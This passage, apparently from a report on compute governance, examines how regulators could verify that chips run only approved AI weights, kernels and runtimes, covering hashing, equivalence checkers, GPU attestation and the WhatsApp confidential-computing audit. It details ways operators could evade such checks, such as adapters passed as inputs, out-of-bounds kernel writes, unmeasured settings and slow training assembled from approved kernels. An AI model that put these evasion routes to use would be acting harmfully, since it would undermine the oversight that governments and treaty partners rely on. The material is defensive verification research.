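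*LoongSage* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning, suggests what a hash must include. When it sends weights between machines as raw bytes, it attaches each array's name, shape, data type and position, because the receiver needs all four to rebuild the arrays. If a hash omitted the names, someone could swap the roles of two arrays of the same shape without changing the hash. The hash should also cover the scale factors of quantised weights, since changing one rescales a whole block of weights.

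Rounding the weights before hashing, so that the 16-bit and 8-bit versions match, would be risky because fine-tuning often moves each weight only slightly. A fine-tuned model could round to the same values as the original and pass as the approved one.

### How a failure would show

None of these failures makes the hash check itself report an error, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

| What goes wrong | Evidence that could reveal it | Limit of that evidence |
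|---|---|---|
| Approved weights sit idle while other work runs | Computing time that the logged answers don't explain | Small jobs fit within the measurement error |
| The program uses other settings or a mask | A verifier reruns logged requests and gets different results | Covers only requests in the log |
| Extra weights arrive as inputs | The same reruns, or an inspection of memory | Adapters can look like cache |
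| Weights change after loading | Repeated checks of the GPU's memory | Misses changes between checks |
| Two models share a hash | Testers try to construct such a pair | Finding none doesn't prove that none exists |

Reruns are the most useful of these for checking a claim about a single output, because they test the whole computation and not just one part of it.

### When a weight check is enough

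Most of these failures require an operator who chooses software to get round the check, and many operators have no such aim. Tinfoil notes that people routinely get different test results from different providers of the same model, and that an accidental misconfiguration can lower quality without anyone noticing. A weight check catches the wrong file, an unannounced quantised version loaded from disk, or an out-of-date model. It also works for secret weights, because the owner publishes only the root hash and users can confirm that the server loads the same model every day without seeing the weights.

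Checking the weights also helps evaluators. Tinfoil (2026) describes a "clean room" in which an auditor supplies a test and the code to run it, and an AI lab supplies the weights and its own inference software. Both sides agree on the computation beforehand, the weights stay inside the protected environment, and the auditor receives the results and a proof of what ran. This ties the results to a specific set of weights, so if the lab later deploys a model with a different hash, the auditor knows that the results may not apply to it.

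In the clean room, the weight check is reliable because the parties have also settled which program reads the weights. More exactly, a weight check constrains what a chip computes if all of the following hold for as long as the chip is running:

- The chip runs only programs that the approving body has examined, in a permitted order.
- The settings of those programs, including the model's architecture, are fixed or stay within approved limits.
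- Whenever a program uses a weight, it reads it from memory that matches an approved hash and that nothing has altered since the match.
- Everything else the programs read can serve only as ordinary input to the approved model, such as text, and never as an adapter, a mask or another set of weights.

In terms of the earlier formula, P, c and W are then fixed or approved, and the operator can vary only x, within limits. The last requirement is easy to overlook. The small model in *Program-as-Weights* and the software that runs it never change, yet Zhang and colleagues point out that one copy can serve an unlimited number of programs, because each program comes as an adapter.

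Tinfoil comes close to meeting these requirements inside a single virtual machine. Its documentation describes software that rejects any weights that don't match the published configuration, and attestation covers both the software and the configuration. But Tinfoil chose that software and wants customers to trust it, whereas a regulator or treaty partner has to deal with an operator who would rather run something else. Baker and colleagues consider a favourable case, in which the verifier can trust the system software and that software can inspect kernels and memory. Even then, they list verifying the workload's code and locating the model and data as an open research problem when the operator may be trying to disguise them.

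## Approving the kernels and the order in which they run

Kernels are the programs that do the arithmetic, so a scheme to restrict the programs as well as the weights might start with a second allowlist. The authority would hash each approved kernel, and the chip would launch no others. The list could be fairly short, because a few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, account for nearly all of a large language model's computation (Vu and Tan, *Racer*, 2026).

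Approving only certain kernels would stop some unapproved work, such as an airflow simulation that comes with its own kernels. But an unapproved language model uses the same few dozen operations as an approved one, and a general matrix multiplication kernel works on any matrices, so the unapproved model would still run on the approved kernels.

It might even let training through. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and let d be the rate at which the loss changes with y. To train the layer, the chip needs two more results:

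change in loss with W: d xᵀ

change in loss with x: Wᵀ d

The raised T means that rows and columns swap places. Both calculations are matrix multiplications. The chip then subtracts a small multiple of the first result from W, which it can do with the kernels for scaling and adding arrays that language models already need. If the approved list includes basic arithmetic on arrays, an operator can assemble most of the remaining training computation from it. The training would be slow, but it would use only approved kernels.

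### What each launch has to match

Each launch combines a kernel with the addresses of its inputs and output. One step of an approved model might look like this:

launch 41: multiply (result of launch 40) by (layer 4 query matrix)

To approve this launch, a checker must confirm that the kernel's hash is on the list, that the first address is where launch 40 wrote its result, and that the second points to memory whose contents matched the approved query matrix. If the operator substitutes another matrix, the kernel check passes but the address check fails. Any launches the operator inserts to compute Dx, the adapter's contribution, may use approved kernels, but they aren't in the approved computation graph.

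The checker therefore has to know where the weights are. Baker and colleagues would have the prover declare this when loading a job. The prover would also declare whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold training data and users' data. Trusted system software would then check the declaration against the code and the data in use. Baker and colleagues warn against treating whatever leaves the cluster after training as the trained model, because a prover could encode other weights in harmless-looking output.

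The kernels also have to stay within their declared addresses. Vu and Tan found a published kernel that processes numbers in blocks of 4,096 and writes out the whole block even when the output has room for only 64. The other 4,032 results overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which in an approved graph might be the approved weights. The kernel would still pass a test that compares only the 64 expected numbers.

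### Four ways to check the sequence

*Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) describes four ways to check what an accelerator runs. It assumes a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator and that outsiders can audit.

The simplest approach is to keep records for people to inspect. The system takes snapshots of memory at random moments and stores their hashes in secure hardware. At an audit, the developer produces the full snapshots, which must match the hashes, along with the code and input data that explain how each snapshot led to the next. The audit exposes the developer's secrets and may take skilled engineers a long time, especially if each company uses a different architecture. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the logs on site unless there is an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or releasing them after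 a delay. Short jobs are hard to catch this way. Taking one snapshot at a random moment in each hour gives only about a one-in-three chance of capturing the 22-minute fine-tuning job described earlier.

Automated scanning avoids most of the disclosure. Software on site classifies jobs by their clock cycles, power use, memory use and communication between chips. Developers don't have to change their code, but they may have to give their kernels to the guarantee processor. A language model running locally could review the logs. The main drawback is false alarms, because a developer may have to reveal secret work to clear one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead build a small, harmless job that sets off the same alarm.

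Missed violations are harder to deal with. An operator who doesn't mind being caught can keep altering a forbidden job until the classifier accepts it. Keeping the classifier secret would deter more cautious operators, but the parties to a treaty may insist on knowing how it works. Running improved classifiers on old logs would also deter them. *ShadowScope* (2025) discusses a related technique, comparing a running kernel's behaviour with a trusted reference from known good runs, which could reveal an altered kernel. It is less suited to spotting different weights, since an ordinary matrix multiplication goes through the same steps whatever numbers it multiplies.

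The developer could instead declare the job's computation graph. In a static declaration, the developer supplies the whole graph beforehand, and the system analyses it, then confirms that the chip follows it. This suits a fixed number of inference steps with a dense network, which uses all its weights for every token. In a dynamic declaration, the developer declares each operation as it happens, and the system periodically checks the graph so far. This works for programs that branch depending on the data, but forbidden work can run between checks.

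Either way, something has to confirm that the declarations are true. If the verifier trusts the accelerator to follow its instructions, the guarantee processor can read the kernels as they arrive. Otherwise, it can recompute random parts of the results. Petrie and Aarne regard dynamic declaration with automatic checks as the most valuable research direction, but it doesn't exist yet. They estimate that building a language to describe the graphs and a system to check them would take about 20 person-years, and that tools to translate kernels into that language would take another 4. Developing automatic checks of the finished graphs would take 4 person-years for basic rules and at least 10 for more sophisticated ones.

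A restricted framework replaces the developer's direct access to the chip with a limited set of functions, which makes some forbidden jobs impossible to express. The framework could leave out loops whose length depends on the data. It could also require developers to enter the number of layers and their sizes, which would make a limit on model size easy to check. For a strict inference service, it might offer a single function that takes the name of an approved model and some text, and does not let the operator supply an address.

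If the framework can't run forbidden jobs, there are no false alarms about them, but developers have to rewrite their software and do without whatever the framework lacks. Petrie and Aarne think that adapting PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming library, might be easier than building a new framework, but they warn of vulnerabilities because its code wasn't written to be secure. The driver and firmware must also ensure that software can reach the chip only through the framework.

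In each case, a sign of failure can have an innocent cause that investigators would need to rule out.

| Option | Sign of a possible violation | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and audit | The declared code doesn't turn one snapshot into the next | Rounding differences between runs |
| Automated scanning | Power or memory readings don't fit any permitted job | A new but permitted kind of model |
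| Declared graph | The chip launches an undeclared kernel, or a recomputed result differs | A bug in the translation tool |
| Restricted framework | The chip is busy when the framework has no job running | Diagnostics or maintenance |

### How big the log would be

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might process 10 kernels per second and that describing each would take 1 kilobyte, so its log would grow by 10 kilobytes per second. They note that a graph covering a million accelerators would grow by 10 gigabytes per second, faster than a solid-state drive can record it, so the guarantee processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves.

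For inference, 10 kernels per second is far too low. Take a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, split across eight H100s so that each GPU holds a slice of every layer. Assume that each layer needs 12 kernels, which is reasonable for a runtime that combines some operations. Each GPU then launches about 1,000 kernels per pass. If the service generates 30 tokens per second for each user, it makes 30 passes per second:

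80 × 12 × 30 ≈ 30,000 launches per second

This isn't an extreme case. Each GPU must read its 17.5 gigabytes of weights on every pass, and at 3 terabytes per second it could read them about 170 times per second.

| | Petrie and Aarne's estimate | Inference example |
|---|---|---|
| Launches per second, per GPU | 10 | 30,000 |
| Log per second, per GPU | 10 kilobytes | 30 megabytes |
| Log for 90 days, per GPU | 78 gigabytes | 233 terabytes |
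| Log per second, 100,000 GPUs | 1 gigabyte | 3 terabytes |

The estimate also looks low for training, which uses bigger matrices. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed multiplies two 8192 by 8192 matrices in about 3 milliseconds, so it could launch several hundred such kernels per second.

The log can be much smaller because the model repeats nearly the same 1,000 launches on every pass. A system that already holds the approved graph can record "ran graph G" and the few details that changed, such as the batch size and the addresses of new cache entries. At 30 passes per second and one 300-byte entry per pass, the log grows by 9 kilobytes per second, about what Petrie and Aarne expected. But something still has to compare every launch with the graph, and it has 33 microseconds for each. That may be enough time to look up a kernel's hash and compare some addresses, but not to analyse an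 unfamiliar kernel, so that analysis has to happen beforehand.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Ideally, an authority would have software that could read any program and decide whether it breaks the rules. Petrie and Aarne mention Rice's theorem as a possible obstacle. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs) has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

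To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program computes a certain unapproved model, M. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q, discards the result, and then runs M. The new program computes M only if Q finishes, because otherwise it never reaches M. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

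Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an authority from approving kernels, because the authority doesn't need a verdict on every program. It can refuse any program that its checker can't verify, though this also rejects some harmless ones. If the list of kernels is fixed, experts can study each one for weeks, and the chip only has to compare hashes. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that comparison, since a hash depends on a program's bytes rather than its behaviour.

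A restricted language also avoids the problem. If every loop runs a number of times fixed in advance and no branch depends on the data, every program finishes and each output is a fixed formula in the inputs. Petrie and Aarne point out that dynamic declaration avoids it too, by recording the operations that took place rather than predicting which branches a program will take. The checker still has to work out what those operations compute together.

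The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real chip's memory is finite, so a checker could in principle try every possible state of the chip, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

### Checking where a kernel reads and writes

Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built *Honeycomb*, which inspects GPU programs before they run so that applications that don't trust each other can share a GPU safely. A validator examines each kernel's machine code when an application loads it and tries to prove that every memory access stays within permitted limits. Security monitors between the applications and the GPU then allow only validated kernels to launch.

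The proofs are possible because most GPU code is very regular. Suppose that thread t of block b (threads are parallel copies of a kernel's code, in groups called blocks) writes one four-byte number to

address = start + 4 × (256b + t)

With 32 blocks of 256 threads, b goes up to 31 and t up to 255. The kernel therefore writes only to the 32,768 bytes beginning at the start address, and the validator can prove this without running the kernel. Where the validator can't prove that an access is safe, the developer adds a check that runs with the kernel.

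Mai and colleagues tested 23 applications on an AMD graphics card. Running the language models BERT and NanoGPT took about 2% longer. Inference with BERT and with ResNet18, an image classifier, needed no extra checks inside the kernels. The validator reads the finished machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler, which is part of a toolchain of about two million lines for this card. Mai and colleagues kept the validator simple, partly because a powerful theorem prover would add hundreds of thousands of lines to the code that users must trust.

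Honeycomb divides each application's memory into four regions, and kernels may modify only one of them. An approval scheme could keep the weights from changing after the hash check by putting them in a region that kernels can read but not modify. But this kind of validation doesn't establish what a kernel computes. Honeycomb correctly allowed the NanoGPT test, which was a training run, and it would also allow an unapproved model to run.

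### Proving what a kernel computes

More recent tools compare a kernel with a simple reference program and try to prove that both compute the same function. They run each program on symbols instead of numbers. For example, if one program outputs (x + y)² and the other outputs x² + 2xy + y², algebra shows that the two agree on every input.

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, presented what they describe as the first such checker for GPU kernels, called Volta. Since no method can decide equivalence for all programs, they restricted it to kernels whose array sizes, thread counts, memory addresses and branches are all known in advance. Volta refuses anything else. They argue that fast GPU kernels usually have this form anyway. They also proved that a procedure can always decide whether a sum of the form

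p₁(x)e^h₁(x) + p₂(x)e^h₂(x) + …

equals zero for every x, when each p and h is a polynomial. Attention produces expressions closely related to these.

Volta proved that several highly optimised attention kernels match a plain version, taking under three minutes for each. It did the same for three matrix multiplication kernels that Claude Code, an AI coding tool, had written. But it compares only the first block of threads in each kernel, on the assumption that the other blocks behave the same way. That assumption is reasonable when checking a colleague's code for mistakes, but an authority could not make it about a hostile operator's kernel. Volta also doesn't support square roots, which the normalisation steps in most language models use.

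Vu and Tan's tool, Racer, runs every block and can follow several launches in a row. They applied it to 2,408 kernels from 41 software projects. It proved 70.5% of them equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in the other configurations tried. It rejected 20.7% without running them, for reasons such as unsupported operations or addresses that depend on the data.

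Vu and Tan also found 82 bugs with Racer's help, which show why an authority shouldn't approve kernels based on ordinary tests. Developers usually run a new kernel and a trusted one on the same random inputs and accept small differences in the results, because rounding varies. Vu and Tan judge that even testing every possible input would catch only 47 of the 82 bugs. One kernel added a small constant instead of subtracting it, and the error was smaller than the accepted difference. Another gave a wrong answer only when an input exactly equaled a threshold, 0.5 by default. These were honest mistakes, but someone hiding an extra function in a kernel would want it to be just as hard to trigger by accident.

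Timing can hide errors too. In many new kernels, one group of threads loads data while another multiplies, and a missing instruction to wait can make the result depend on which group is faster. In *SentryWard*, Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026) first prove that a kernel's synchronisation works the same way under every possible timing. They then check that threads don't interfere with each other's memory and finally compare the kernel's formulas with a reference. One kernel they examined had passed all 1,534 of its tests but gave wrong results in 637 of them when the researchers inserted a delay.

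Of 189 kernel configurations from 12 widely used libraries and compilers, SentryWard verified 105 and flagged 64 for possible errors. It couldn't handle another 17 because their control flow was dynamic. Successful checks took a median of 14.9 seconds. An authority that required such a proof would have rejected 44% of these configurations, including 19 of the 21 from FlashAttention, a popular attention library. Most of the rejected kernels presumably work well enough in practice, so the requirement would disrupt a lot of honest work at first. But maintainers have used the tool's reports to fix bugs in several libraries.

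These proofs treat numbers as exact, so they don't cover rounding, and each one applies only to particular array sizes and launch settings. All three tools read PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate language, while the chip runs machine code translated from it. The translation can change whether a kernel is correct. Wu and colleagues found a kernel whose PTX lacked a necessary wait, but NVIDIA's compiler happened to add one, so the machine code was correct. An authority that approves PTX has to trust the compiler not to turn a correct kernel into an incorrect one.

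Even a perfect proof shows only that a kernel multiplies whatever matrices it receives, so the authority still has to check the graph and the addresses.

### When the graph depends on the data

A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts. A small network, the router, picks a few of them for each token. Petrie and Aarne note that a standard static graph can't describe the router's choices in advance, because they depend on the data.

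There are too many possible routes to list. If a layer has 512 experts and uses 10 per token, there are about 3 × 10^20 possible sets of experts for each token. The chip could make the graph static by running every expert and discarding the results it doesn't need, but the experts would then require about 51 times as much arithmetic.

Approving the rule for choosing is more practical. In the graph, the approved router would produce ten expert numbers, and the next kernel would use the matrices with those numbers. The checker would have to show that the numbers came from the router and that any number from 0 to 511 leads to approved weights, but it wouldn't have to predict them. SentryWard already supports part of this for some kernels. Users can state limits on a value that a kernel reads from memory, and a solver then checks whether two memory accesses could overlap. The same approach would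 suit the KV cache, whose entries many runtimes find through a table of addresses. But kernels whose loops or branches depend on the data remain difficult, and they account for all 17 configurations that SentryWard couldn't handle.

### Kernels that don't exist yet

Many runtimes compile a kernel only when they first need it, for the exact array sizes in use. Because of this just-in-time compilation, an authority can't hash the kernel beforehand.

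The operator could instead compile everything in advance. A model with 12 kinds of kernel and 20 permitted batch sizes would need 240 versions. At SentryWard's median of 14.9 seconds each, a computer could check them all in about an hour if they all pass. If a batch falls between two permitted sizes, the runtime can pad it to the larger one, which wastes a little arithmetic. Some software already works under similar limits. Driscoll and colleagues point out that JAX, a popular AI framework, requires fixed array dimensions, and that its compiler, XLA, needs to know the sizes and the flow of data beforehand to optimise heavily.

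Alternatively, the authority could approve the compiler and have the chip accept whatever it produces. This is more convenient, but the compiler becomes part of the trusted software and has to run somewhere the operator can't tamper with it. It also has to restrict its input, because a general-purpose compiler will compile unapproved programs too.

Even kernels compiled in advance soon go out of date. Vu and Tan describe how developers rewrite the same operations for each GPU generation, number format, programming language and type of service. For example, the runtimes vLLM and SGLang each have their own kernel for the same common normalisation step. AI agents now write kernels too. If human experts had to review every new version, operators would either wait for approval or run old, slow code.

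Equivalence checking could spare the experts from reviewing every kernel. The authority could approve a few dozen reference functions and automatically sign any kernel that a checker proves equivalent to one of them. The experts would then review the references and the checker, which change less often than the kernels. Wu and colleagues mention two projects, TensorLean and TxVerify, that prove kernels correct at the PTX level. TxVerify uses AI agents to help write its proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. If agents can produce a proof along with each new kernel, faster kernel development need not lengthen the queue for approval.

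The authority also needs a way to withdraw approvals. If it only adds signatures, an operator can keep launching an old kernel after somebody discovers that it writes outside its output array.

### Constraining the form of the program

Baker and colleagues suggest a check on training code that doesn't depend on recognising individual kernels. The code would have to be divided into functions that fit this pattern:

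W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i))

g(i) = ∇L(f(W(i), X(i)))

Here W(i) is the weights at step i, X(i) is a batch of training data, f runs the model and L is the loss. The gradient, g(i), is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The update rule, u, computes the change in the weights from the gradients so far. In the simplest kind of training, u multiplies the latest gradient by a small negative number. More elaborate common methods, such as Adam, also fit this form. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping u simple by limiting it to fewer than 10,000 characters of Python.

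The pattern is meant to stop a prover from faking a training run. Without it, the "training" code could read finished weights hidden in the data and copy them into place. With it, the function u receives only gradients, so it cannot read the data directly. When the verifier reruns a sample of the training, it connects the functions itself, keeps them isolated from each other, and can replace the gradient calculation with one it knows is correct. Code divided this way may be slow, so the prover might also submit a faster version, and the verifier would check that the two give similar results.

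The functions f and L remain much less restricted. For example, a loss could reward the model for moving towards weights that the prover already has. Baker and colleagues would therefore focus other checks on the code that runs the model and computes the loss.

A similar pattern for inference would keep the weights fixed:

W(t) = W(0), with the hash of W(0) on the allowlist

(C(t+1), z(t)) = f(W(0), C(t), x(t)), with C(0) empty

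x(t+1) = the next token of the user's text, or s(z(t)) once the text ends

At step t, the approved graph f takes the approved weights, the KV cache C(t) and a single token x(t). It produces an extended cache and a score z(t) for each possible next token. A simple function s then picks a token from the scores. Only f may write to the cache.

This leaves no input that could carry an adapter. The matrix D from the earlier example would have to be a fourth input to f, and f has only three. D can't be passed as x(t), because f interprets x(t) as a token number, which carries only 17 bits when the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. D can't be passed through the cache either, because the cache starts empty and only f writes to it. A runtime that saves the cache for a frequently used prompt would have to prove that f produced the saved cache with the same weights.

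Both patterns describe high-level code, and the verifier still has to establish that the kernels on the chip carry out that code and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this "an unsolved problem" in their discussion of devices that intercept data, including kernels, passing between chips. They outline two approaches. The verifier could work out which kernels and data the declared code should lead to and compare these with what the devices recorded, or it could reconstruct the code from the recorded kernels.

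The equivalence checkers solve part of this problem, because they can match one kernel, or a few in a row, to a reference. Vu and Tan also cite TrainVerify, which checks a plan for training on many devices against a single-device version but doesn't examine the kernels. A verifier would have to connect these two kinds of check across about 1,000 kernel launches per pass and several GPUs, and the operator may have deliberately chosen confusing kernels.

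An authority can avoid the matching problem by compiling the approved model itself. It would publish the exact kernels and the order of launches for one type of server. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar proposal, in which the authority issues the GPU code. The checker would then compare each launch with a known list and would never have to interpret unfamiliar kernels. Operators would lose their own optimisations, and the authority would have to produce a new version for every model and type of server. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a small number of approved models used only for inference, but almost certainly not for a company that trains new models and changes its code every day.

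## Approving the runtime, driver and firmware

On an ordinary server, the operator controls the program that has to compare each launch with the approved graph. The operator also controls everything else a kernel passes through on its way to the GPU, including the libraries and the driver. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly at NVIDIA, points out that the software that sends a kernel does not check whether it is the intended one.

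In the paper's example, a robot runs several AI models. If the program on the CPU launches a different model in place of the obstacle detector, every kernel is genuine and the GPU's record looks normal, but the robot may fail to detect obstacles. Starting an approved kernel with the wrong number of threads can also change its result. An authority that approves kernels therefore also has to approve the software that chooses and sends them, and everything underneath that could alter that software.

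### What to measure, in boot order

The usual tool for this is a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that contains a complete operating system. The hardware measures the virtual machine's contents at launch, before any of its programs run.

Approval starts with the server's firmware and the CPU's microcode, because a fault in them could falsify every later measurement. On AMD processors, the key that signs the attestation report depends on the versions of this low-level software, so a verifier can read the versions from the key's certificate.

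The next layer is the hypervisor, which divides a server among several virtual machines. Confidential virtual machines are designed on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile. Their measurement excludes it because the hardware stops it from reading or changing their memory. This protects a customer's data, but the hypervisor can still start other virtual machines, so a scheme meant to control the whole server would need the host's measured boot to cover the hypervisor.

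Inside the virtual machine, the measurement must cover the operating-system kernel, GPU driver, libraries, runtime and all their settings. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how this works in a service that runs AI models on users' private messages. AMD's security processor hashes only the virtual machine's firmware, operating-system kernel, start-up settings and a small set of initial files. Those files contain the hash of the main file system, and code in those files checks the file system against that hash before use. Programs in the main file system then check the GPU, followed by the application and the model. The measurement in *C8s* (2026), a design for running many confidential machines together, similarly extends from the firmware to the deployed application.

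| Component | What an unapproved version could do | What can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Server firmware and CPU microcode | Falsify later measurements | The CPU's attestation report |
| Hypervisor | Start other virtual machines, or give this one false information about its hardware | The host's measured boot, if anyone requires it |
| Operating-system kernel, with its initial files and start-up settings | Switch off the checks on every program above it | The virtual machine's launch measurement |
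| GPU firmware | Weaken the GPU's memory protection | The GPU's attestation report |
| GPU driver | Send the GPU different kernels or addresses from those the runtime chose | The virtual machine's measurement |
| Libraries and compilers | Replace an approved kernel | The virtual machine's measurement |
| Runtime | Build a different graph or load an adapter | The virtual machine's measurement |
| Launch arguments, environment variables and configuration files | Select another model, or make an approved program load extra code | The virtual machine's measurement, if its designers include them |

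NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, a specification for companies that run someone else's secret model, similarly requires fresh evidence about the CPU, the GPU, the virtual machine's image, the approved launch configuration and the state of the firmware. If any of this fails to match, the system must withhold the key that decrypts the model's weights.

An authority could use this idea and hold the keys to approved models, so that only approved software could read their weights. But an operator who already has another model's weights in readable form needs no key to run it.

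### What the GPU attests

Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out the details of NVIDIA's process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), mostly by intercepting communication between NVIDIA's software and an H100. Each GPU leaves the factory with a secret fused into the chip. At start-up, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a key for signing reports. A program in the confidential virtual machine then checks the GPU in this order:

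1. It verifies a chain of five certificates that leads to NVIDIA, and asks NVIDIA's servers whether any of them is no longer valid.
2. It requests a signed report, which holds 64 records. Each has the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
3. It reads the driver and video BIOS versions from the report, downloads the correct hashes for those versions and compares them with the records.
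4. If everything matches, the user can declare the GPU ready for work.

NVIDIA generates the correct hashes when it builds the driver and the video BIOS, according to its *Introduction* to the service that supplies them. A match therefore shows an outsider that the GPU has the firmware NVIDIA released, but not what that firmware does.

In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a modified driver and finding that the GPU's attestation still passed. The reply explains that the report's "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The driver runs on the CPU, so the virtual machine's measurement has to cover it.

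Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends secure boot, which makes the virtual machine load only signed GPU drivers. Google treats the official driver as the root of trust for attesting the GPU, because the driver sets up the encrypted session with the GPU. Intel also splits attestation, using its own verifier for the virtual machine and NVIDIA's for the GPU.

NVIDIA's newer chips keep this division. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the evidence as a measurement of the virtual machine plus a report from the GPU. Blackwell's main addition is to encrypt the direct links between GPUs, which Meta notes the previous generation left unencrypted.

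Outsiders will find it hard to judge how far to trust the GPU's half. NVIDIA publishes the source of some parts, but Gu and colleagues had to infer much of the rest by comparing their experiments with NVIDIA's patents. When they read about 4.2 million register locations with confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of its registers do. They found weaknesses in several routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU, and reported them to NVIDIA. They could not judge whether the route that CUDA programs use is secure, because the CUDA runtime library and part of the driver are closed-source.

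### Whether the GPU attests individual kernels

It does not. Nothing on NVIDIA's full list of attestation claims identifies a kernel, an application or an AI model.

Neither kernel signing in NVIDIA's confidential mode nor signed firmware limits the GPU to approved kernels, though statements by NVIDIA and Meta could suggest otherwise. NVIDIA writes that confidential mode encrypts and signs kernels before they cross the connection from the CPU to the GPU. The keys come from the session between the virtual machine and the GPU, so the signature shows only that a kernel arrived unaltered from that machine, which would sign an unapproved kernel in the same way. Meta writes that signed firmware ensures that only software approved by NVIDIA can execute on the GPU. This is true of the firmware, but kernels need no signature from NVIDIA.

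The hash of a measured virtual machine's image can still cover kernels indirectly, if the image contains the kernel files and the runtime launches only those files. Meta registers an "LLM runtime kernel cache" in a public log, alongside its models and programs. This is presumably a store of kernels compiled in advance, so they would have their own hash. In both cases, the virtual machine's software checks the kernels, and the GPU would run any other kernel that this software sent it.

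*WarpGuard* is designed to collect direct evidence of what ran. It records each launch, identifies the kernel from its contents, and checks that this kernel and this number of threads are allowed at that point in the program. It also records the path that execution takes through the kernel's code, because researchers have shown that a running kernel can be diverted from its intended code, which a check at loading time would miss. Recording every thread would produce too much data, so *WarpGuard* makes one entry for each group of 32 threads that run in step.

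The prototype runs with moderate slowdowns on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. Lindenmeier and colleagues assume that the operating system, the driver and the CUDA software are trustworthy. A hostile operator could replace all of these, so a treaty would require the same recording inside a measured virtual machine. The recording would also have to work on much larger GPUs.

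### What WhatsApp's measurement left out

Gloria Z uses the term "measurement completeness" for the requirement that the launch measurement cover every component that influences inference. She thinks attestation may be most likely to fail through gaps in coverage, because an operator can exploit them without breaking any cryptography.

The best-documented case is WhatsApp's Private Processing service. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but some users want an AI model to summarise them. Meta therefore runs the model in confidential virtual machines, and the app sends messages only to machines that pass attestation. Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for flaws. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security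 Assessment with Fix Review*, 2025).

Two of the eight were gaps in the measurement. The virtual machine read a file of environment variables (named settings that programs look up when they start) that the measurement didn't cover. It also accepted from the hypervisor unmeasured tables describing its hardware. An insider could have used either gap to run their own code in the protected machine while attestation still passed.

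Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that developers must either measure an input or treat it as potentially hostile. Meta added the expected hash of the hardware tables to the launch measurement. It treats the environment variables as potentially hostile and now accepts only a fixed set, with values of up to 50 characters drawn from letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

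The second repair might not be enough for an allowlist. Fifty harmless characters can't contain a malicious program, but they could specify a different model, fewer layers or an adapter file. Each of these changes what the chip computes, even if it doesn't threaten a user's privacy. A governance scheme would have to measure every such setting or fix its value in the image.

Three of the other serious findings were about how the service checked its evidence. The app did not require a fresh report for each connection, it relied on the version number that the CPU's firmware reported instead of the one in AMD's certificate, and the servers running the language models did not verify the GPU's attestation. Meta fixed all three before the launch.

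The WhatsApp servers loaded weights from pickle files, a Python format that can contain code that runs when the file is opened. This was a minor finding for WhatsApp, but it matters more for weight approval. If an authority tested only the model and then approved the file's hash, it would also approve any code hidden in the file. Meta switched to a runtime that doesn't load models from pickle files and now uses safetensors, a format designed to avoid this problem. An allowlist should require a format like safetensors.

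Another minor finding, still open at the end of the review, was that Meta's hashes of private items don't preserve the structure of the files. Meta answered that these items can't introduce unmeasured code. That is a reasonable answer about privacy, but it would not satisfy an authority approving weights, because the same numbers in a different arrangement can compute something else.

Meta resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four. Trail of Bits rated the remaining eight as low-severity or informational. The consultants did not review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware and drivers or attempt physical tampering, so this unusually open audit covered only part of the stack.

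Attestation passes even when someone exploits a gap in the measurement, so the gap produces no warning. Trail of Bits thinks negative testing, or deliberately supplying bad inputs, would have caught many of the problems. An authority could list every file, setting and device that the virtual machine accepts and change each in turn. Each change should either alter the measurement or stop the machine from starting. If it does neither, someone has to show that the input can't affect the computation. Changing 20 on-off settings one at a time takes only 20 tests, but the settings have more than a million combinations, and these tests can miss settings that are harmful only when combined. Hard-coding the settings in the image is usually easier than proving that every combination is safe.

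### Programs that change after launch

Even a complete measurement describes the machine only at launch. Gloria Z notes that someone who later takes control of the operating-system kernel could modify programs, swap libraries or alter configuration files.

Designers respond by reducing what can change. Meta loads each application package once, when the virtual machine starts, and has to restart the machine to load a different version. One file channel closes before the first user request arrives. Another stays open for files that need refreshing, such as the list of withdrawn software, and the virtual machine validates each file. Tinfoil puts a small boot program in the measured initial files. The program runs before everything else, enforces the requirements in a measured configuration file, obtains the GPUs' attestation reports and adds them to the machine's own report.

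Just-in-time compilation also creates new programs after launch, so the authority would have to rule it out or approve the compiler too.

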